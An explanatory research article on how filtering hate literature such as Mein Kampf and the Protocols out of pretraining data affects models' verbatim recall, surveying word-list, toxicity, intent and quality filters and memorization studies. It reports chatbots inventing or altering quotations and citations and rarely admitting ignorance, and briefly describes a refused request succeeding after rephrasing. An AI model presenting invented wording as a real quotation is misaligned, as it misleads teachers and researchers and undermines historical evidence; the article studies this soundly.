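# Filtering Extremist Text from Pretraining Data and Its Effect on Verbatim Recall of Hate Literature

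## What is the worry about filtering hate literature out of training data?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text, which developers usually clean before training. This cleaning often removes hateful and abusive documents, which can include works that matter to historians, such as Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, the forged *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* and the Nazi press. The worry is that a model trained on plenty of writing about these works, but on little or none of their text, will make up a passage when someone asks for a real one.

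Suppose a history teacher is preparing a lesson on Nazi propaganda. She knows that Hitler wrote about the *Protocols* in *Mein Kampf*, and she asks a chatbot for the exact wording and the chapter. She may get:

- the correct wording, in German or in a published translation, with the right chapter;
- altered wording, close to the passage in sense, with some words swapped, dropped or added;
- invented wording, which sounds like Hitler and appears nowhere in the book;
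- an abstention, meaning that the chatbot tells her it does not know the wording.

If the model abstains, the teacher has to go to the library. Altered or invented wording can do her much more harm, because it appears in quotation marks with a chapter number and looks exactly like a correct answer. If she puts an invented passage on a handout and a pupil looks for it, the pupil will find that her evidence about Nazism was false, which helps anyone who wants to claim that the rest of the evidence is false too. Altered wording is probably harder to catch, since a colleague who knows the book will recognise the idea and see no reason to check the words. A "confabulated quotation" is invented or substantially altered wording that a model presents as real.

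Both failures turn up in ordinary use. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and checked the answers. They found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation. The figure was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot. One Perplexity answer, about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, contained both kinds of error. A union leader had said that her members "can't afford" to have "savage pay cuts", but the answer quoted her as saying they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The answer also included two quotations that the evaluators could not find anywhere. The assistants could look up the news stories they cited, so the 12% is not an estimate of how often a chatbot would misquote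 *Mein Kampf* from training alone.

A model might also make up the chapter number. *GhostCite* (2026) collected 331,809 academic references from language models and could verify only about half of them. A hand check of 400 references flagged as invalid found that 392 were fabricated. A chapter of a famous book is presumably easier to get right than the details of an obscure paper, but a precise-looking reference doesn't guarantee that the source exists.

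### Knowing about a book and reciting it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The developer assembles a body of text, called a corpus, and a program breaks it into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model works through the corpus, predicting each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The finished model consists of those numbers. It has no copy of *Mein Kampf* to consult unless somebody connects it to a search tool or pastes in the text. Filtering means removing documents, or parts of documents, from the corpus before training begins, so the model never trains on them.

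Deleting every copy of the *Protocols* from the training data would leave a model's knowledge that the book is a forgery more or less intact, because thousands of articles state that fact in their own words. But the deletion might well stop the model from reciting the opening sentence of the ninth chapter, which it can learn only from text that contains that sentence. Producing a passage word for word, without being given a copy, is called verbatim recall. Researchers say a model has memorized a passage when training has stored it in a way that lets them make the model output it.

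*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested whether 14 models could reproduce ordinary books they had not been trained on. The researchers chose four books that came out after all the models had been trained. They gave the models 50 tokens at a time from these books and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50. No text unique to the four books reached the study's minimum threshold, a probability of 0.1%, but a copyright notice and some popular quotations from older sources did.

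This supports the worry, but a model can evidently recall a line that many other writers quote, even without training on the book in which it appears. And the four books were so new that the models had not been trained on commentary about them either, whereas *Mein Kampf* has attracted a century of commentary.

### The works in question

Hate literature here means books, pamphlets, periodicals and manifestos written to promote hatred of a group. *Mein Kampf* is Hitler's mixture of autobiography and political treatise, published in two volumes in 1925 and 1926. It sold over 12 million copies by the summer of 1945 and is easy to find online today, according to the Holocaust Encyclopedia's *Mein Kampf*. The *Protocols*, first printed in a St Petersburg newspaper in 1903, purports to be the minutes of secret meetings at which Jewish leaders plot to control the world. The Holocaust Encyclopedia's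 *An Antisemitic Conspiracy* describes how journalists and courts exposed it as a fake. *Der Stürmer*, Julius Streicher's antisemitic weekly, ran from 1923 to 1945, and Germans could read it in display cases near bus stops, parks and factory canteens, according to the Holocaust Encyclopedia's *Public posting of the antisemitic newspaper "Der Stuermer" (The Attacker)*.

Attackers' manifestos are the newest kind of hate literature. *The Great Replacement*, a 74-page file, went online minutes before the mosque shootings in Christchurch in March 2019. New Zealand's censor banned it, ruling that it promotes terrorism in a way likely to persuade its intended readers (Classification Office, *The Great Replacement classification decision*, 2019). After a gunman killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, the acting chief censor said that such killers now publish these documents to encourage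 others to follow them (Classification Office, *White supremacist 'manifesto' banned*, 2022).

The exact wording of the older books depends on the edition or translation. Translators completed four full English versions of *Mein Kampf* before 1945, and more than one still circulates, so a sentence can be faithful to one translation and look garbled beside another. The text of the *Protocols* varies even more across editions and languages, and its publishers often changed it to suit local events. Anyone testing a chatbot's recall of either work has to choose an edition first, or they will mark some genuine quotations as false.

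### Who needs the exact words

Most people who ask about these works need only an accurate summary, but historians often need the exact words. In 1921 *The Times* of London showed that much of the *Protocols* was copied from an 1864 French political satire, Maurice Joly's *Dialogue in Hell Between Machiavelli and Montesquieu*, which does not mention Jews. A demonstration like that compares the two texts side by side, so it needs the original wording rather than a paraphrase.

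Courts also use hate literature as evidence. The Nuremberg judges did not find that Streicher had joined the conspiracy to wage war, and the case against him for crimes against humanity relied heavily on what he had printed. The prosecution submitted 23 *Der Stürmer* articles from 1938 to 1941, and the judges quoted from them (The Holocaust History Project, *International Military Tribunal "Blue Series," Vol. 1, p. 302*).

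New Zealand takes this need seriously even though it bans the Christchurch manifesto. The Classification Office (2022) disclosed exemptions that let people hold the text for media reporting and for a challenge to the ban itself. Those who held it for the challenge had to keep it under tight security and destroy it when the exemption ran out. The Classification Office (2026) also published conditions under which lawyers in the coroner's inquiry may read the manifesto only on paper and may not copy any part of it. These restrictions make the manifesto an especially bad text to misquote, because a New Zealander who gets a supposed line of it from a chatbot cannot lawfully check it without permission, whereas the teacher can check a line of *Mein Kampf* against a library copy.

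Content moderators need a manifesto's wording to distinguish posts that copy it from posts that discuss it. Some people want to check whether a quotation is real. A writer in The Nation (2026) tried to trace one with Gemini, which attributed it to Naomi Klein. When the writer asked for the source, Gemini withdrew the attribution and answered that no such quotation existed from Klein, Bruce Springsteen or Bernie Sanders.

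### The argument in four steps

Two more terms help here. A primary text is the hateful work itself, in any edition or translation. Secondary text is writing about the work, such as scholarship, journalism or encyclopedia articles, and it may quote parts of the original. The worry then comes to this:

1. Filters remove the primary texts from the corpus.
2. Secondary texts stay in.
3. What stays in is too thin for exact recall.
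4. When a user asks for a passage anyway, the model fills the gap by inventing one.

Any of these claims can be false even if the others are true. Removal may be incomplete because copies of *Mein Kampf* are all over the web, and a filter that looks for slurs could miss a long political treatise.

Filtering may also remove secondary texts. The Nuremberg judgment quotes some of Streicher's most dehumanising sentences in order to condemn them, and a filter that scores a page's wording without regard to who is quoting whom might remove the judgment along with *Der Stürmer* itself. A model trained without such secondary texts would be short of facts about the newspaper, which is arguably a worse problem than being unable to quote it.

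The claim about thinness is weakest for famous lines, for the reason the experiment with new books suggested. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) also gives some evidence that models can complete text that researchers deliberately removed from the training data. Its examples include an alphabetical index, a run of calendar dates and a list of American presidents with their terms of office, which are all easy to continue from the pattern or from general knowledge. A page of Hitler's prose would not be easy to continue in either way, so this finding gives little reason to expect a model to reproduce a book that was removed from its training data.

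That leaves invention. A model with a gap could abstain, and if it reliably did so the first three claims would be nearly harmless. The available signs are not encouraging, though none comes from a test on hate literature:

- The EBU and BBC study, with answers mostly from May and June 2025, counted refusals to only 17 of 3,113 questions, and its evaluators complained that the assistants rarely admitted to not knowing.
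- A New York Times correction, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, concerned a remark by the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that turned out to be an AI tool's summary of his views, rendered as a quotation.
- Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* contained several false or misattributed quotations from ChatGPT and Claude, according to the OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026).
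- Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, made up quotations from witnesses to Holocaust massacres, in an example from a 2024 UNESCO report that IHRA's *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory* summarises.

The Poilievre case most closely resembles what the argument predicts, because the tool presented the gist of his opinions as his own words. But such cases are known only because somebody caught them, so they don't show how often this happens. The same limit applies to court cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports 712 decisions about AI-invented material by December 2025. The count comes from law lecturer Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists false quotations separately from cases that never existed.

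In a more systematic study, *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) examined 666 chatbot answers about wartime atrocities in Ukraine. In English, Bard and ChatGPT answered roughly 70% of general questions about the Holocaust accurately. The chatbots usually did well on the massacre at Babyn Yar and worse on lesser-known episodes such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv, as one would expect if thin coverage in the training data leads to mistakes. But the answers date from September 2023 and concern facts, not quotations, and the researchers did not examine the models' training data.

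No experiment seems to have followed a single hateful book through all four steps.

The argument for filtering is that a model trained on less hateful text may be less likely to produce hate, and that this benefit far outweighs the value of being able to recite a page of *Mein Kampf*. Anyone who needs the page can find it in a library or through a search tool, and a model that lacks the page can be trained to indicate that.

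### Not knowing and not telling

A chatbot may also withhold a passage because of its developer's policy, regardless of what the corpus contained. After pretraining, developers can train the model further to refuse, or add separate safeguards that block certain answers, so a model can refuse to recite a text it has memorized.

If the teacher reads "I can't provide that passage", it is hard for her to tell whether the model lacks the wording or is withholding it. Makhortykh and colleagues had to separate answers that safeguards had blocked from those that were merely irrelevant. Bard's missing answers came from safeguards, while Bing Chat's were mostly irrelevant replies.

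The confusion can itself do harm. A user who is refused may conclude that the model has memorized the passage and is withholding it. Suppose the teacher then rephrases her request, explains that it is for a lesson, and the chatbot complies. The text will look genuine, and she will have less reason than before to suspect that the model never memorized the passage.

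## Which texts do the filters remove?

A chatbot can only withhold wording that its model has learned, which depends on what the developer left in the corpus. Developers usually run several filters in sequence. Some target pornography and others bad writing, and most have little to do with hate. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering methods into eight groups. A few of these methods are hardly filters. Google, for instance, trained the early language model BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books without checking either for harmful content.

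Five kinds of filter matter most for hate literature, and the easiest way to compare them is to send the same pages through each. Suppose a crawler, the program that collects web pages for a corpus, brings back these four:

- a complete English translation of *Mein Kampf* on a single page;
- an article in which a historian quotes two paragraphs of the book;
- a thread from a neo-Nazi forum;
- an encyclopedia entry about the book.

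Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind, so the outcomes below are inferences. Those marked "by rule" follow directly from a filter's published rule. The rest are judgements based on how the filters handled other text.

| Filter | Complete *Mein Kampf* | Historian's article | Neo-Nazi thread | Encyclopedia entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of web addresses | Stays, unless its site is on the list | Stays | Goes if its site is on the list | Stays |
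| Word list (C4 corpus) | Goes, by rule | Goes if it contains a listed word, by rule | Almost certainly goes | Goes if it contains a listed word, by rule |
| Toxicity classifier | Probably goes if the worst passage counts; unclear if the average counts | Much the same risk as the book if the worst passage counts | Probably goes | Probably stays |
| Classifier of intent | Should go, but may slip through | Should stay, but is easy to misjudge | Should go, but may slip through | Should stay |
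| Quality filter | Probably stays | Probably stays | Uncertain | Probably stays |

### Blocklists and word lists

A developer using a blocklist drops every page from a listed site without examining the text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that blocklists were used for FineWeb, a large open corpus of web pages, and for Meta's Llama 3 models. It adds that the method may work well against pornography but does not directly address other offensive text. A blocklist removes a neo-Nazi forum only if somebody has listed its address. *Mein Kampf* is harder to catch this way, because a copy may sit in a large digital library, and blocking the library would remove everything else in it.

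Word-list filters do check a page's text, but only for the presence of listed words. The best-known example is the filter used for C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed every document that contained any word on a published list (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*). The list came from Shutterstock, the picture library, which uses it to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* gives the test for including a word as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is reasonable for search suggestions, but a filter built on it removes pages regardless of why they use a listed word.

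Most of the English list is sexual, but it also contains ethnic slurs, "white power" and "swastika", along with ordinary words such as "snatch" and "suck". Hitler explains in *Mein Kampf* how he designed the party's flag, so an English translation almost certainly contains "swastika", and the rule removes any page with that word. The German original uses *Hakenkreuz* instead, but C4 includes only English pages. Because the rule applies to each web page separately, if a site publishes the book chapter by chapter, the rule removes only the chapters that contain a listed word.

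The same rule removes a museum's description of an SS armband. One mention of the flag is enough to remove the historian's article or the encyclopedia entry, so whether C4 keeps either is largely a matter of chance. The *Protocols* might well pass, because it was published before the Nazi party existed and is presented as the minutes of a meeting, a form that seldom calls for slurs. However, a translation could be removed for using "snatch" instead of "seize".

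Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, give some idea of what remains in a corpus cleaned like this. They used the language model GPT-4o to label 3 million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. A page counted as toxic if it promoted something harmful rather than only discussing it. Toxic sexual pages made up 2.2% of the Common Crawl sample and 0.5% of the C4 sample. For toxic pages about hate and violence, the figures were 0.2% and 0.3%. The cleaning evidently removed much of the pornography, but there is no sign that it reduced the share of hateful pages. The comparison is rough, because C4 also went through other cleaning and GPT-4o makes many mistakes when labelling hate.

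Topical pages on hate and violence made up 1.2% of the Common Crawl sample and 2.8% of the C4 sample, probably because C4's makers had removed shopping pages and other clutter. So the word list did not strip C4 of writing about hate in general. It may still have removed much of the writing about Nazism, a topic these percentages do not show separately.

A word list made specifically for hate speech can also flag harmless text. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested one such list and the Shutterstock list on Common Crawl sentences that named a real person. The five most frequent matches from the Shutterstock list were all sexual or vulgar. Those from the hate-speech list included "slave" and "blacks", which any history of American slavery would contain, and "married to", which would appear in a biography. The hate-speech list flagged under 1% of the mentions of people, while the Shutterstock list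 flagged 1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the group. C4's makers dropped whole documents rather than single sentences, so their rule would have removed more text than these percentages suggest.

### Scores, thresholds and long books

A toxicity classifier gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely people are to judge it abusive, hateful or obscene. The developer picks a threshold and removes any text that scores above it. Google's Jigsaw unit trained Perspective API, the tool that researchers test most often, on online forum comments that human annotators had marked for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity.

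The amount of text removed depends heavily on the threshold. Longpre and colleagues applied Perspective to a version of C4 made without the word list. Removing documents that scored above 0.95 reduced the data by 2%, while a threshold of 0.7 reduced it by 14% and a threshold of 0.3 by 39%. Perspective's documentation recommended anything from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the developer's goals. Two developers could therefore both follow the documentation, yet one would keep a historian's article that scored 0.6 and the other would remove it.

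Longpre and colleagues also examined the Pile, an open collection from 22 sources, and found that books were the most toxic kind of text in it. They suggest that strong language and erotic subjects are the reason, so the result probably reflects novels more than political treatises. They also found that highly toxic documents were about 2.5 times as long as the average document in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile.

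Length matters for a book like *Mein Kampf* because somebody has to decide how to turn thousands of sentences into one score. When Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective on web pages, they cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and kept the highest score. Suppose a developer did that with a book of 3,000 pieces, and only one piece in a thousand typically crossed the threshold. If the pieces were independent, the book would have about a 95% chance of failing:

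1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A filter that scores a document by its most extreme passage will almost certainly remove a complete copy of *Mein Kampf*. But a historian's article that quotes the book's two worst paragraphs can receive the same score, because the same passage determines both scores. Averaging the scores of all passages would lower the article's score, because its commentary is less extreme than the quotations. It would also lower the score of *Mein Kampf*, since Hitler writes at length about his youth, party organisation and propaganda techniques.

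A developer can also score and delete single sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested Perspective on sentences with a threshold of 0.8, and it flagged only about 0.1% of their sample. Longpre and colleagues scored whole documents and lost 5% of C4, even at a higher threshold of 0.9. The samples differ, but scoring sentences rather than documents probably explains much of the gap. Deleting sentences would leave *Mein Kampf* in the corpus but would tend to remove its most notorious lines.

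Which texts are removed also depends on the classifier. On the same sentences, Perspective flagged 459, a program called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a classifier behind the open corpus Dolma flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier did. Two corpora described as "filtered for toxicity" can therefore be quite different because of the classifier alone, apart from any difference in threshold.

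### When the classifier meets old prose

These classifiers were trained on web comments, whereas the best-known hate literature is a century old. Arnett and colleagues encountered this mismatch while preparing Common Corpus, an open collection built largely from out-of-copyright books and newspapers, most of them from the 18th and 19th centuries. When they tested an existing classifier on a sample, it gave a toxicity score of 0.99 to both a Bible passage about what the Israelites may eat and a newspaper report of a man who attacked his mother with a razor, and 0.97 to the inscription on a French church bell.

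The researchers suspect that archaic language raised the score in the first case, and that capital letters and scanning errors raised it in the last. They picked these examples from the highest-scoring texts, so the examples do not show how often the classifier is wrong. A badly scanned 1930s translation of *Mein Kampf* might score high for reasons unrelated to antisemitism, while a paragraph of its racial theory in measured prose might score low because it looks nothing like an abusive comment.

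The researchers then built a new classifier, Celadon, with a finer scale. They used the language model Llama 3.1 to label 2 million samples of old text and trained Celadon on a third of them. Celadon scores a passage from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A text that mentions a stereotype objectively gets 0, so in principle a filter based on these scores would keep a historian's account of one. A text that openly promotes hatred gets 3.

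What happens next depends on the sum of the five scores:

- up to 3 points, with no 3 in any single category, and the text stays as it is;
- from 4 to 6 points, or a 3 in one category alone, and it stays with a content warning;
- 7 points or more, and it goes to a language model for rewriting.

The researchers kept these thresholds lenient to preserve the historical character of the collection. A passage of *Mein Kampf* that got the maximum score for race and religion, and zero in every other category, would have 6 points and stay in the corpus word for word, under a warning. One more point for violence would mean it was rewritten. Celadon also gives scores one level too low more often than one level too high. Its weighted accuracy, which corrects for the huge majority of harmless passages, was between 70% and 75% in every category.

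Rewriting causes a separate problem for anyone who wants exact quotations. The instructions are to remove the toxicity while keeping the style and word choice as close to the original as possible. A model trained on rewritten passages from Hitler would therefore learn sentences that resemble his but that he did not write.

### Sorting pages by intent

Mendu and colleagues distinguish toxic pages from topical ones to keep filters from removing texts such as the historian's article. Under their scheme, the Nuremberg judgment is topical even though it quotes *Der Stürmer*, which is toxic.

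The distinction is hard to apply. Two experts labelled 491 web pages by hand, and the researchers tested GPT-4o against those labels, using a long prompt with guidelines and examples. GPT-4o found 61% of the pages that the experts considered toxic for hate or violence, and 73% of its flags were correct. Running GPT-4o over trillions of tokens would be too expensive, so the researchers also trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, to reproduce its labels. HarmFormer found only 44% of the toxic pages for hate and violence, and 59% of its flags were correct. For sexual content, it found 88% of the toxic pages, and 92% of its flags were correct.

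Most of HarmFormer's false alarms for hate were what the researchers call reporting pages, which relay somebody's hateful statements without endorsing them, as the historian's article does. This is probably the most worrying result for the teacher from the earlier example, because the filter was designed to keep such pages but still misclassified them as propaganda. HarmFormer's F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error, was 85% overall but 51% for hate, so a developer who saw only the overall score might not realize how much worse the filter did on hate.

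A complete *Mein Kampf* is difficult to classify for a different reason, because HarmFormer takes in at most 1,024 tokens, which is a few pages of a book. The first chapter opens with Hitler's birthplace and his father's career as a customs official, so a developer who ran the classifier only on the beginning of the file would be testing autobiographical text. The developer could run it on every part of the file instead, but would again have to decide how many harmful parts justify removing the whole book.

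Even with these errors, the labels suggest that secondary text is plentiful. GPT-4o labeled about 6 pages as discussing hate or violence for every page promoting it in Common Crawl, and about 12 for every one in FineWeb. The true ratios may be lower, because GPT-4o missed many toxic pages in the smaller test, but the labels would have to be very wrong for pages promoting hate or violence to outnumber those discussing it.

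### Quality filters

The filters that remove the most text are quality filters, which do not target hate. They compare each page with a reference collection of good writing and discard the pages that resemble it least. OpenAI's reference collection for GPT-3 was Wikipedia, books and a set of web pages, and Meta's for the first LLaMA model was pages cited in Wikipedia.

Quality filters can miss hateful text because it is not always badly written. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in their data had higher quality scores than less toxic ones, partly because of books, which are well edited and often contain strong language. *Mein Kampf* has a poor reputation as prose, but a published translation has full sentences, paragraphs and chapters, which most web pages lack.

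Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one quality filter on Wikipedia and another on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They then counted how many of the sentences flagged as harmful by word lists and toxicity classifiers remained after filtering. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and 93.5% of the harmful ones, or 90.5% according to a table in the same paper. On either figure, the filter was more likely to keep a harmful sentence than an ordinary one. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the harmful ones.

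"Harmful" in that test mostly meant vulgar or insulting, and the sentences came from ordinary web pages, so the test is only indirect evidence about a political book. It does show that quality filtering can't replace a filter against hate. It is hard to predict whether a quality filter would remove the neo-Nazi thread, because the thread looks nothing like Wikipedia, but plenty of harmful text got through in the test.

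Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company prepared the corpus for its first open model. The English web data began at about 101 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut it by 53%, rules about things like document length cut the remainder by 68%, and a quality classifier cut what was left by 55%. Less than 7% of the original tokens remained.

Most web text was therefore removed before any filtering for hate, so if a copy of *Mein Kampf* is missing from a corpus like this, a hate filter did not necessarily remove it. Near-duplicate removal would also tend to reduce many copies of the same translation to one, which affects how well a model can learn it. Reflection also tested its quality classifier on difficult cases, including well-written documents on taboo subjects, evidently to check whether the subject was distorting the quality score. Its description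 of the test gives no titles.

### What developers disclose

Reflection's report contains almost nothing about filtering hate speech. Its account of safety filtering before training covers duplicates, personal data and content that is "not safe for work", which usually means pornography. Reflection promises "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" in future. If the list of safety filters is complete, a page of *Mein Kampf* was checked for quality but not for hatefulness. The adult-content filter may also catch some hate speech, but the report doesn't discuss this.

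This is still more than many companies have published. Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models, among them GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers did not mention filtering for harmful content in their reports. Google wrote in its Gemini report that it does "safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies". In its report on Gemma, a smaller open model, it mentioned simple rules and classifiers but gave no thresholds. These reports date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers see a decline in openness since the early 2020s, when anyone could compare the filtered and unfiltered versions of C4.

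*Common Corpus* by Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describes the full collection that Arnett and colleagues had worked on. The collection holds about 2 trillion tokens, and both the text and the Celadon classifier are public, so anyone can inspect them. The historical part consists of books and periodicals at least 80 years old, including about 2 million volumes from the Internet Archive. The *Protocols*, *Mein Kampf* and almost the whole run of *Der Stürmer* are old enough to qualify, but they are not necessarily in the collection, because each work also had to be out of copyright and available from a suitable European or American institution. The account of toxicity filtering does not name any works that Celadon caught.

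The other studies also report only on kinds of text, such as books, toxic pages or sentences that name a person, so they don't show whether a particular translation of *Mein Kampf* is in C4, the Pile or FineWeb. A book can also disappear from later corpora because of copyright, whatever its content. Books3, a large collection of books that many developers had trained on, went offline after a legal complaint.

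A researcher could check the open corpora fairly easily by searching the released text for a few distinctive sentences from each English translation of *Mein Kampf* and from the common versions of the *Protocols*. The sentences should come from different chapters and include some that other writers rarely quote, since a famous line could appear in a hundred articles even if the corpus doesn't contain the book. Only the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can run that search on their corpora.

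## How often must a model see a passage before it can recite it?

Models memorize only a small part of what they train on and can rarely recite a passage that appears only once, so finding a copy of *Mein Kampf* in a corpus would not show that a model trained on it can recite the book. In one controlled experiment, exact recall first appeared somewhere between 4 and 16 copies. But those models were fairly small, and the number depends on the size of the model and the corpus, and on how much of the passage the user supplies.

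### The usual test

Like the earlier test on brand-new books, the standard test prompts the model with 50 tokens (about 38 words) and checks whether it reproduces the next 50, but the text comes from the training data. In the simplest version, the model always outputs the most probable next token, so each passage gets one attempt and either passes or fails.

A test that checks only a model's most probable continuation can miss text the model has memorized. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. One of Meta's Llama models failed this test because its most probable continuation differed slightly from Fitzgerald's text. But chatbots normally pick tokens partly at random, favouring the probable ones, and with this method the model had a 14% chance of producing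 Fitzgerald's exact words on each attempt.

The researchers also counted near misses, allowing up to five edits in 50 tokens, where an edit adds, drops or replaces one token. They tested OLMo 2, an open model, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Using the simple method, the largest version, with 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), completed 0.61% of the passages exactly and about another 1% within five edits.

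A near match is almost as useful to a copyright lawyer as an exact one, but whether it works as a quotation depends on the edits. In the *Gatsby* tests, typical edits changed only spelling or punctuation, which a historian could accept. But five edits are enough to remove a "not" or change "nation" to "race", and the passage would still pass the looser test. A good score on that test therefore doesn't guarantee that the teacher gets a quotation she can use.

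The test can also overstate memorization. Stanford AI Lab researchers describe a list of medical abbreviations that one model completed perfectly, although the list occurred only once in the training data. An earlier version of the same model, saved before training had reached the list, completed it too. The model had inferred what the abbreviations stood for. To show memorization, researchers therefore need to know what the model would have produced without training on the passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets out when matching text is valid evidence of memorization, partly because litigants now cite this research in court without always checking whether the evidence is valid.

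### Why asking for a quotation is harder

A teacher who asks for "the passage where Hitler discusses the *Protocols*" doesn't supply its first 50 tokens, and if she could, she would probably already have the text.

Those opening words help a great deal. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, the study with the new books, also tested prompts of different lengths on books that the models had trained on. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The teacher's request contains none of the passage, so even the 50-token result probably overstates how much she will get.

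The closest experiment to her situation is in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which planted invented biographies in a model's training data and then asked the model for personal details, such as the person's university. When the prompt contained most of the biography, a model that had trained on 16 copies got the missing detail right almost every time. Accuracy fell significantly when the prompt contained only the person's name. The experiment tested recall of facts, and exact wording should be harder to recall.

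Chatbots are also harder to test in this way. Their later training teaches them to answer a user rather than continue the user's text, so they often fail a completion test on passages they have memorized. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this point about commercial systems in *Extracting books from production language models*. A chatbot's failure to continue a sentence from *Mein Kampf* is therefore weak evidence that its model has not memorized it.

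The prompt doesn't have to match a passage's opening exactly. The Stanford researchers changed the family's surname and house number in the first sentence of *Harry Potter* and still got the original ending. Sometimes a title may be enough. heise online's *Autocomplete* reports that the German music rights society GEMA won a case against OpenAI over song lyrics that GEMA said ChatGPT had reproduced almost exactly on request. But a hit song is short and presumably appears on many websites, while a paragraph from the middle of a long book has neither advantage.

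### Bigger models, more copies, longer prompts

Much of this research builds on *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which tested the GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. The test passages appeared between two and about 900 times in the training data.

They found that a model with ten times as many parameters completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. The models were more likely to recite a passage exactly if it had more copies, and they rarely recited anything that occurred only a few times. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of prompt and 65% after 450. All three relationships were roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of model size, number of copies or prompt length adds about the same number of percentage points.

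The percentages are much higher than they would be for ordinary text because the researchers deliberately chose many heavily repeated passages. As a check, they also tested GPT-2, an older model trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's successes came from memorization rather than good guessing.

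The effect of model size also appears in newer models. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, the number of passages it could reproduce exactly or nearly exactly rose from 240 for the 7-billion-parameter version to 4,324 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Limited storage is one reason a model can't recite most of its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates, from small models trained on random tokens, that a model can store roughly 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. If that holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which would leave a model of that size about 0.002 bits per token. It could easily store any one book, but only a tiny fraction of the whole corpus.

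### Planting passages and counting copies

Carlini and colleagues relied on the repetition already present in the Pile. This makes it hard to tell whether repetition itself causes recall, because text that appears 500 times on the web, such as a software licence, differs in many ways from text that appears twice. Later researchers avoided this problem by inserting passages into the training data themselves.

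In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) took partly trained versions of Pythia, a family of open models, and continued their training both on the original data alone and with new passages mixed in. The passages were 256 tokens long and came from web pages published after Pythia's data was collected. After seeing a passage once, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could recite at most about 12 tokens of it on average, or roughly nine words, and that number fell as training went on.

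Repetition made a large difference, especially for bigger models. A model with 2.8 billion parameters recited longer stretches after 20 exposures than one with 160 million did after 40. Both models usually did worse when the researchers shuffled a passage's tokens. The models evidently rely on their general knowledge of how English works, since token order should not matter much to a model that simply stores strings.

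In a related test, Huang and colleagues looked at tokens that a model had recited from memorized passages. The twin model, which had never trained on those passages, still predicted about a quarter of the tokens correctly. The researchers suggest that a model may store only some of the words and fill in the rest by ordinary prediction. Quotations produced this way can contain errors, because ordinary prediction will sometimes pick a word that fits but isn't the one the author used.

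*Hubble* is larger and gives clearer numbers. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch, on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. They inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, the biographies and other material into this text, randomly assigning each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed existing web pages that matched the inserted text, so these counts should be close to the true ones.

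For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, 4 copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability that the model gave to its wording. When the model was asked to continue the passage exactly, an effect began to appear only at 16 copies, which does not mean that 16 copies are enough for reliable recitation.

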